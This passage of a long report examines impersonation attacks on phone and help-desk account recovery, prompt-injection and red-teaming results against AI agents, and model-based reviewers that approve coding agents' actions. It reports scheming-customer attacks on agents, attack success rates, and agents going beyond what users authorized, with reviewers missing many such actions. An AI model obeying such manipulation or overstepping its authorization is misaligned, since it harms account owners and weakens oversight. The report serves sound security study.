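| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recently dialed numbers (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recently dialed numbers (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recently dialed numbers (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No successful authentication (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | No successful authentication (3) |

At the three large carriers, the callers passed checks that an attacker can rig. Anyone could learn the date and amount of the victim's last payment by buying a refill card in a shop and adding credit to the account. An attacker could also trick the victim into calling a particular number, then name that number when support staff asked about recent calls. Callers needed to pass only one check, even if they had failed several others.

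At Tracfone and US Mobile, the simulated attacker couldn't answer any of the questions, but staff made the change anyway in nine of 20 calls, and the carriers' systems didn't stop them. Some staff also gave hints. For example, an AT&T representative let a caller guess at a date and indicated whether each guess was getting closer.

Lee and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because a real attacker could look up the victim's address or fake the caller ID. Tracfone and US Mobile might have done much worse against someone who had searched public records. But the researchers assumed that victims would fall for the phone-call trick, and most of the successes that used recently dialed numbers depended on it. The study covered only ten calls per carrier, all to prepaid services, and is now seven years old. T-Mobile told the team in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records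 to identify customers, and in November 2023 the US communications regulator adopted stricter rules for all carriers.

### Help desks under attack

Company help desks have had similar trouble, with costlier results. In April 2025, intruders entered the networks of the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. Executives from both companies described the intrusions to a parliamentary committee that July.

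Co-op described its attack more clearly. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Rob Elsey, its chief digital and information officer, said that the attackers impersonated a colleague and "successfully answer[ed] a number of security questions" to get that person's account reset. They began to misuse the account about an hour later. Co-op's monitoring detected this within minutes, and the company says it prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware, but they still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. Whoever reset the account apparently carried out the required check, which the impostor passed.

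Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved, but he didn't say that a help desk had reset a password. His testimony doesn't establish that the attack was a help-desk failure, though it may have been one and people often cite it as one. Marks & Spencer estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries.

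Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, in July 2025 over an August 2023 attack that Clorox says cost about $380 million. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure Clorox says it required. Help-desk staff were supposed to direct callers to a self-service tool. If the tool was unavailable, they had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name, and after a reset they had to email both the employee and the manager.

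According to Clorox, Cognizant's staff did none of this. It alleges that they gave an attacker new passwords over several calls, reset multi-factor authentication and changed the phone number that received login codes. In one of the complaint's three partial transcripts, the caller says they can't connect without a password and the support worker offers to provide one.

These remain one side's allegations. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, "which Cognizant reasonably performed", and blamed Clorox's own security for the damage. Even if the staff had asked both questions, a prepared attacker could probably have found a manager's name and a username. The emails afterwards might have helped more, because the real employee or manager could have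 raised the alarm.

Staff can also help attackers knowingly. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support workers to steal customer data. According to Molly White's newsletter, these workers reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. Fortune (2025) reported that the breach could cost Coinbase $180 million to $400 million.

The workers took names, addresses, images of identity documents and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, which criminals then used to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send money. The same details could help an impostor answer security questions at another company. The workers didn't reset any accounts, and Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* says they took no passwords or private keys.

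An AI agent can't take a bribe, so replacing these workers would remove one risk. But the agent would need access to much of the same data to do their job, and an attacker might get it to reveal that data without paying anyone. The engineers who maintain the agent could take bribes too.

### Are agents any worse than people?

In the Princeton study, staff at the three large phone companies missed the fraud in all 30 calls, so we can't assume that a person would have caught a fraud that an agent missed. This doesn't show that an agent would do better than a person, or even as well. The help-desk cases became news because they went wrong, and nobody has reported how many impostors the same desks turned away, so their failure rate is unknown. The Princeton study does give a failure rate, but only for phone companies in 2019. In a fair comparison, callers who know only a name and a username would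 use the same script to try to get accounts from an agent and from human staff working under the same rules.

Those rules matter at least as much as who applies them. An agent that followed AT&T's 2019 procedure would still have moved the number for every caller who had bought a refill card. At Co-op, an agent that asked the same security questions would have heard the same correct answers. An agent improves on people mainly when staff fail to follow a sound procedure, as they did at Tracfone and US Mobile and allegedly did at Cognizant. Even then, a reset program that enforced the procedure would also have stopped staff from bypassing it. Lee and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want better training but say that it isn't enough without technical safeguards, and that staff shouldn't see a customer's information until the customer has proved who they are.

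Critics of agents point out that human mistakes are usually independent. If one tired clerk wrongly resets an account, the next clerk may refuse, whereas every attacker who finds a flaw in an agent can exploit it. On Instagram, a single missing check exposed about 20,000 accounts. The Princeton results complicate this contrast because staff who follow the same bad rule also make the same mistakes, and the large carriers' procedures failed in the same way on every call.

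But exploiting a bad rule takes longer over the phone. If each call lasted 15 minutes, 20,000 calls would take 5,000 hours, and someone at the carrier might notice the pattern before the attackers finished. With an AI agent, attackers can open many chats at once. Variation among human staff can also help. Seven of the ten calls to US Mobile failed, and each failure gave the company a chance to warn the customer, if it had a procedure for doing so.

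How much this matters depends on the kind of account. On a consumer platform, each account is a separate target, so the total damage grows with the number of times an attacker can repeat a trick. In a company network, one reset may be enough to do enormous harm, as at Co-op. Variation among a company's staff helps attackers, who can keep calling until somebody careless answers. An agent that applies a sound, fixed check could therefore be safer for a company than a large help desk, although the same agent with a flawed check would be far more dangerous on Instagram.

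Another good argument from supporters is that a company can fix an agent for everyone at once. Meta disabled its recovery tool on the day it says it discovered the attacks. The phone companies moved much more slowly. The Princeton team warned them in July 2019, T-Mobile reported its change six months later, and the regulator's rules did not come until 2023. But a quick fix only helps once someone has noticed the problem, and attackers may have been using Meta's tool for more than six weeks before Meta turned it off.

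## The case against giving models authority over identity

Critics of AI agents doubt that quick fixes like Meta's last. They expect attackers to find another way to persuade the same model, so they want companies to keep models out of decisions about who owns an account. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text in a single stream.
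2. Nobody knows a method that reliably makes the model obey the instructions and treat the stranger's text only as information.
3. An attacker who fails can try again, change the wording and pass on whatever works.
4. Accepting someone as the owner hands over everything behind the account.
5. Therefore, a model's judgment must not be what stands between a stranger and an account.

The first two premises rest on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, which David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described. Researchers have tried to detect injected instructions, train models to put their operator's instructions first, and mark which part of the input is data. David C thinks these methods make attacks harder but don't create a real boundary. Blocking known phrases helps even less, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

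To estimate how much harm an injection could do, David C recommends assuming that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. The worst case is fairly mild for a model that summarizes news articles, but if a recovery agent can reset any account, the worst case is that anyone on the internet can do the same.

The critics' conclusion follows more directly from a rule that David C also repeats from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger has no privileges over an account, so a model reading the stranger's messages should have none either, beyond what the public reset form offers everyone.

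The premises don't quite establish that conclusion, because they show that a model can fail but not how often it does. Ordinary security measures can fail too, and companies rely on them when failures are rare enough. David C's own advice is that a system may be a poor use for a language model if it can't tolerate the remaining risk. Whether account recovery can tolerate that risk depends partly on how often attackers succeed.

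### Where Schneier and Willison differ

Within days of the first reports of the Instagram takeovers, the security writer Schneier (2026) wrote in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class". He concluded that chatbots built on language models "are not trustworthy enough for this application".

In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, a short comment on 404 Media's report, Willison (2026) objected that Meta had connected its chatbot in a way that let it skip through the entire recovery process. Willison thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, and advised companies not to give support bots access that allows "one-shot account takeovers".

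Under Willison's advice, a company could keep a chatbot in the recovery process if taking over an account also required something the chatbot could neither supply nor waive. Schneier's wording seems less permissive, but his comment is only four sentences long and may be about chatbots that act alone.

Willison's diagnosis fits the Instagram case better than Schneier's. Schneier is right that nobody can list every story or wording that might persuade a model, but a company doesn't need that list if it can block the result they are all meant to produce, as a working address check would have done. A commenter on Schneier's post made the same point.

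Schneier's claim is stronger when the account owner has lost access to every registered address and can offer only an explanation. A person or a system then has to judge that explanation, and no simple rule separates true explanations from false ones.

### What attackers achieved in 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to attack AI agents, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a set of rules and a harmful goal. In one, the participant tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models without knowing which model they faced.

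Of about 1.8 million attack attempts, roughly 62,000 succeeded, or 3.4%. The published success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session could contain several attempts. Attacks made directly in conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect prompt injections in 27.1%. For prohibited actions, the category closest to a wrongful reset, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. An impostor usually talks to a recovery agent directly, so the 4.2% rate is more relevant, unless the agent also opens documents or old messages that the impostor could have written.

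The organizers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks to form the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. These rates are high partly because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on some model. A beginner writing their own attacks would do much worse, though they might not if they copied one that works.

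IBM researchers ran a smaller test that was closer to account recovery. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), one AI system played a dishonest customer and another played a customer-service agent bound by a written company policy. In 20 airline scenarios, the customer wanted something the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. With OpenAI's GPT-4o on both sides, the customer succeeded in 70% of single tries and, given four tries, succeeded at least once in 85% of the scenarios.

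For 30 retail scenarios, the researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before taking sensitive actions, and gave it an authentication tool. Agents kept this rule much more often. GPT-4o broke it in 2.5% of tries, and broke it at least once in four tries in two of the 30 scenarios (6.7%). The weakest agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, did so in 14 scenarios.

The researchers also tried a naive customer, who asked for forbidden things without planning how to get them. In the retail scenarios, the naive customer never succeeded against an agent built on DeepSeek-V3, but the scheming one succeeded within four tries in a third of the scenarios. A success rate of zero can therefore mean that the attackers were weak.

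Reminding the agents of the policy before every reply reduced violations. But the scheming customer still succeeded by the fourth try more than 80% of the time, on average, against the best defence. Nakash and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small and fully simulated. They gave the attacker the whole policy, which a real impostor might not have, but didn't let it learn from failed tries, as a real impostor would.

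The authentication rule in the retail test was only text that the model was supposed to follow. If the shop's software had refused every sensitive action until the verification tool confirmed a match, skipping authentication would have gained the customer nothing. Even GPT-4o's two failures were therefore avoidable, which supports the critics' view that this rule belongs in ordinary code.

### How far the rates have fallen

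Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. A second Gray Swan competition covered 13 models, mostly from 2025, and tested only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

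In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it. An impostor who asks for a reset doesn't need this concealment, because the impostor is the user. For account recovery, a more useful measure is how often the agents took the harmful action at all, which was 1% to 3% of attempts for the more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

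Gray Swan has kept running the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between January and August 2026 and a public bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

Developers also publish success rates in system cards, the testing reports released with new models. The table gives results for Anthropic's models as reported by the news site VentureBeat, the agency Digital Applied (2026), and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one system card. "Safeguards" are extra protections that Anthropic can turn on.

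| 2026 | Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% across 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | ART benchmark, 19 scenarios | 0.1% on one attempt; near zero at 100 | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
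| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing | 31.5% per attempt, or 0.5% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The ART benchmark gives the best comparison over time. Every model tested in 2025 broke the rules in at least 20% of scenarios after a single attack. The rate was still about 18% for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but only 0.1% for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Arguments that rely only on the 2025 rates are therefore out of date.

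Other results are less reassuring. Mythos Preview, which had a rate of 0.1% on the ART benchmark, failed in 5.9% of attempts in the browsing test without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed more than one time in six in another. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% on the coding test used for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, although the older Opus 4.6 had scored zero on coding in February. The higher rate is more likely due to better attacks than to a weaker model.

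OpenAI's results are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks made directly through chat and a higher one for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. That suggests progress, but a model can resist jailbreaks and still follow an instruction planted in an email. Anthropic has also released a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz reviewed its system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best current rates may therefore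 be lower than those in the table.

Even when a test records no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, Opus 4.8 resisted every attack in all 129 browsing environments. But if its true failure rate were 2.3% per environment, it would still get that result about one time in 20. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

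### Why a small rate can still fail

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1%, Mythos Preview's rate on the ART benchmark, an attacker has an even chance of getting in after 693 attempts and about a 63% chance after 1,000.

A thousand attempts is not many, since the average participant in the first Gray Swan competition made about 900 and an attacker with a script could make far more. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a company would need *p* to be about one in 100,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 attempts without a failure.

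Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the formula can badly overestimate or underestimate the danger. It overestimates the danger for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface. At 17.8% per attempt, success within 200 attempts should be practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%. In the IBM airline test, the formula predicts a 99% success rate within four tries, but the attacker's actual rate was 85%.

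The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. An average of 17.8% can combine scenarios where the attack usually works with others where it never does, however often it is repeated. In an extreme case, a model might always be fooled about one account in 1,000 and never about the rest. Its average failure rate would be 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts on an account chosen at random would have only a 0.1% chance of success, instead of the 63% expected if each attempt were independent.

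This protects an owner targeted by a particular attacker, but not the platform, because an attacker who will take any account can try each of the 1,000 once and expect to get one. The Instagram attackers who wanted usernames to sell were in that position.

The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers learn. In the second Gray Swan competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. For several models, the success rate increased partway through, possibly because participants had found something effective and started reusing it. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so switching to a different company's model may not provide much protection.

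Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Once an attacker has found a working attack, this repeat success rate matters more than the original one. Suppose the first success takes 1,000 attempts, and the same attack then works half the time on other accounts. Taking over 1,000 accounts would require about 3,000 attempts, compared with a million under the formula's assumption of a constant 0.1% success rate.

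A company can respond by limiting *n*. If it allows five recovery attempts per account, a 0.1% success rate gives an attacker only a 0.5% chance of taking over any one account. But across 100,000 accounts, the same limit allows 500,000 attempts and about 500 takeovers. The company therefore also has to notice when many accounts receive similar requests. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. This helps only if early attempts fail. On Instagram, the missing check let the attackers' requests through, so there may have been few failures to notice.

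### When a small rate is good enough

Supporters of agents can reply that security is never perfect and that a near-zero rate of successful attacks is fine for many actions. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $20 and is fooled once in 1,000 fraudulent attempts. The company would lose at most $20 on average per 1,000 attempts, probably much less than it would spend on having staff review them. It bears the loss itself and can stop issuing refunds if the losses grow. David C's advice allows for this, because the business can easily tolerate the remaining risk.

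Account recovery differs on each of these points. A company can't cap the harm at $20 when a thief reads somebody's messages, and one employee's account can give the thief access to a whole company network. Returning the account doesn't undo the damage, because the thief may already have copied its contents. The owner bears much of the loss while the company saves on support costs, so the company may accept a higher failure rate than the owner would.

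It can also be hard to tell which actions are low-value. Even telling a customer the date and amount of their last payment can be risky, because in the Princeton phone study those details were enough to get the customer's number moved to another SIM card. A company that sorts actions by value should therefore consider what each one would help an impostor do next, including at other companies.

Another weakness of the reply is that the published rates mostly measure how often an attacker gets a model to break a rule or do something its user doesn't want. An impostor whose story satisfies the company's procedure can succeed without the model doing either, so a model could score 0% on every test in the table and still have a high rate of false accepts.

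Most of the critics' argument also applies to people. The threat researcher Ian Goldin told KrebsOnSecurity to expect many more attacks like the one on Instagram, but a help-desk worker also receives the company's rules and the caller's story through the same channel, and the Princeton callers usually got what they wanted. If a model's judgment must not decide whether a stranger gets into an account, it's hard to see why a hurried clerk's should. Critics who accept this would want a fixed check in both cases, but then an owner who has lost everything the check accepts can't recover the account.

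## The case for models as reviewers of access requests

Fixed checks can't settle every access request, so some requests need a reviewer's judgment. One proposal is to give that job to a second model, separate from the AI agent doing the work, that only approves or refuses proposed actions. Its supporters argue that it decides better than a person who has already clicked "approve" fifty times that day.

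Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex normally asked the developer for permission before going beyond narrow limits. Both now offer a model that answers in the developer's place. Some of the commands these models review are privileged actions, such as changing a production database or granting a role in a company's cloud account.

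*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate model to review agent actions. Developers train the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish, and OpenAI can test and improve it separately from the agent.

### What each reviewer sees

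*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version, auto mode, which sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, as do actions that match narrow rules the user has written. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers can normally undo them. Everything else, including most commands and any contact with outside services, goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

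The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. It compares the action with more than twenty rules, covering things such as destroying data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work, and checks whether the user authorized it.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because attackers can plant text in them. But without those results, if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

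OpenAI's version, Auto-review, applies to Codex when it runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders but by default can't use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a review starts only when the agent requests an action outside those limits. The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's does: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their results. It can also run read-only checks, but it doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning.

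### After a refusal or an error

The agent can usually keep working after a refusal. Both products give it the reviewer's reason and tell it to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the developer, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

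Claude Code blocks the action if the classifier returns no verdict. Codex distinguishes a timeout from a refusal and sends the agent a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

Blocking a request when the reviewer's answer can't be read is the safer choice, but it can make a broken reviewer look like a strict one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example, in which a small model reviewed 160 requests, half of them permitted, and had to answer in a fixed format. It let through none of the forbidden requests but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones, because the receiving program could not read most of its answers. When the researchers forced its output into a valid format, it still blocked every forbidden request and let through 71 of the permitted ones. A company that checked only whether forbidden requests were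 blocked would have seen no difference between the two versions.

### How people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. On its own, the figure is weak evidence of that, because most prompts are for routine commands and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1% of requests, and OpenAI counts that in the reviewer's favor.

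Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. So for many developers, the realistic alternative to a model reviewer is no reviewer. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they pay more attention to an occasional large decision than to a stream of small ones. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

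Anthropic tested human attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then had auto mode review the same commands.

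The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements in each direction, so readers can calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the model and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of what auto mode missed, so an inattentive person adds very little as a second check.

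Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate didn't change with session length. The testers' decline looks like fatigue, though those who got through that many prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared about a test environment that held none of their own work. Developers protecting their own company's database would probably do better, though it's hard to say by how much.

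Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

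In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a short post on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that having a model review actions is better than constantly asking people to approve them. He pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, but it has extended auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

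### The companies' error rates

The August study measured only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones. Anthropic had published figures for both kinds of error in March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

Seventeen percent of 52 is only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to notice too.

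Anthropic chose this balance between missing overreaching actions and blocking ordinary ones. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, about twenty times as many as the full system. Developers would probably have gone back to turning prompts off.

OpenAI illustrates its results with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without any review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

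In this example, a fixed check, the sandbox, handled 93% of the actions before any model had to judge them. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox before trying to make the reviewer more lenient.

The 99.1% approval rate measures convenience more than safety, because OpenAI calculated it on requests that its own users had approved. To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic cases of an agent going too far, and it refused 90.3% of them. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a reviewer ever to provide firm guarantees.

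### Why an independent test found 81% missed

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues got a very different result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks, such as cancelling old jobs, restarting services and deleting stale files. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that went beyond the answer key, auto mode allowed 115, or 81%. It also blocked 20% of the permitted actions.

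Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from what each team counted. Auto mode never sent 93 of the 253 actions to its classifier, because it exempts those kinds of action. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 64 of 91, or 70%. That rate measures the model's judgment, while the 81% figure describes what a user of the whole product would experience.

The tasks were also much harder than Anthropic's cases. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so an agent might delete a colleague's old file along with the user's own. The command looks the same in both cases and doesn't seem dangerous. They call their result a stress test and say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

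A third reason emerged in November. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three products' reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions respectively. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

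Yang and colleagues then looked at what the reviewers had known and found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the user's request or in earlier tool results. In one task, the user asked for old files to be deleted from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but the request didn't specify whose files to delete. A careful human reviewer with the same information might have approved the deletion too.

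The researchers added one sentence to each request stating the missing rule, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. They then resubmitted the same recorded actions.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With the rule stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
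| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for every product, which rarely happens when a company just makes a reviewer stricter. When the agents redid the tasks with the rules stated, they attempted no forbidden actions. Much of the 81% is therefore due to people specifying poorly what they want, and a better reviewer can do little about that.

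A stronger model didn't help much either. Replacing Codex's reviewer with a stronger one raised the number of misses from 77 to 82 out of 84, although OpenAI reports that more powerful models do better in its own tests. With Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 because the stronger model declined to answer whenever a case reached the second stage, and Claude Code treated each missing answer as a decision to block the action. The same change raised the number of wrongly blocked actions in another set of tasks from 23 to 134 out of 224.

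Even when given the rules, Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions it had identified as unauthorized. In one run, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorization and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that their effects were small or reversible. A fixed check could prevent this error by refusing any action that the model rates as unauthorized.

These results come from honest requests. The added sentences were always correct and complete because they came from the answer key, whereas a company writing its own rules would miss some. The Claude Code results also rest on only 24 forbidden actions. Still, the pattern matches what Anthropic found when it examined its own classifier's misses. In most of them, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Models seem much better at recognizing a destructive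 command than at working out what somebody has permission to do.

### Reviewing employees' access

Managers who review employees' permissions also get fatigued. They receive long lists of names and entitlements with little explanation, and Microsoft described the result as "often a checkbox exercise" when it introduced its Access Review Agent.

Microsoft ended that agent's public preview on March 27, 2026, after customer feedback, and said there would be no general release. It plans to use what it learned in its ordinary review tool. The preview was cautious, handling at most 35 decisions per review and leaving out administrator roles, the permissions that would do the most damage in the wrong hands.

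The product's recommendations came from fixed scoring, not the language model, so neither the product nor its withdrawal provides much evidence about a model's judgment. The score used facts such as whether the employee had signed in recently, still worked for the company, had just changed jobs, or had much in common with others who held the same access. A clear explanation from the model might help a tired manager, but it might also make the manager more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

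Anthropic gives one example of a model reviewing a new grant. An employee asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. This is a good use for a reviewer because the employee had stated how much access they needed.

The error rates from coding give a rough idea of how much clear rules could matter. Suppose employees make 10,000 access requests, and the company should refuse 100 of them. At Anthropic's March rates, a model would wrongly grant 17 and wrongly refuse about 40. At the rates Ji and colleagues measured for reviewed actions, it would wrongly grant 70 and wrongly refuse more than 3,000. At Yang and colleagues' rates for Claude Code once the rules were stated, it would wrongly grant about 8 and wrongly refuse about 200. The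 figures for real access requests would differ, but a company could probably gain more from writing down who may have what than from buying a better model.

A reviewer also needs to know what a grant would do, since a group or role often carries more permissions than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a similar idea on coding agents by running each command in a sandbox and giving the reviewer a short report of what had changed. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which unexpectedly replaced the program's source code. Auto mode had allowed the command because it was what the user had requested, but the report made the damage obvious. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the whole process cost about two cents per task. A similar report for an access request could list every system the new permission would open.

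### Models compared with written policy

Several studies have tested models on access decisions. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) trained a small language model to decide who could do what in a system for submitting and grading homework. The system had seven policies. For example, students could replace their own homework only before submitting it, and nobody could grade it until it had two reviews. The model reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 14.5% to 58.5% for three conventional kinds of access control.

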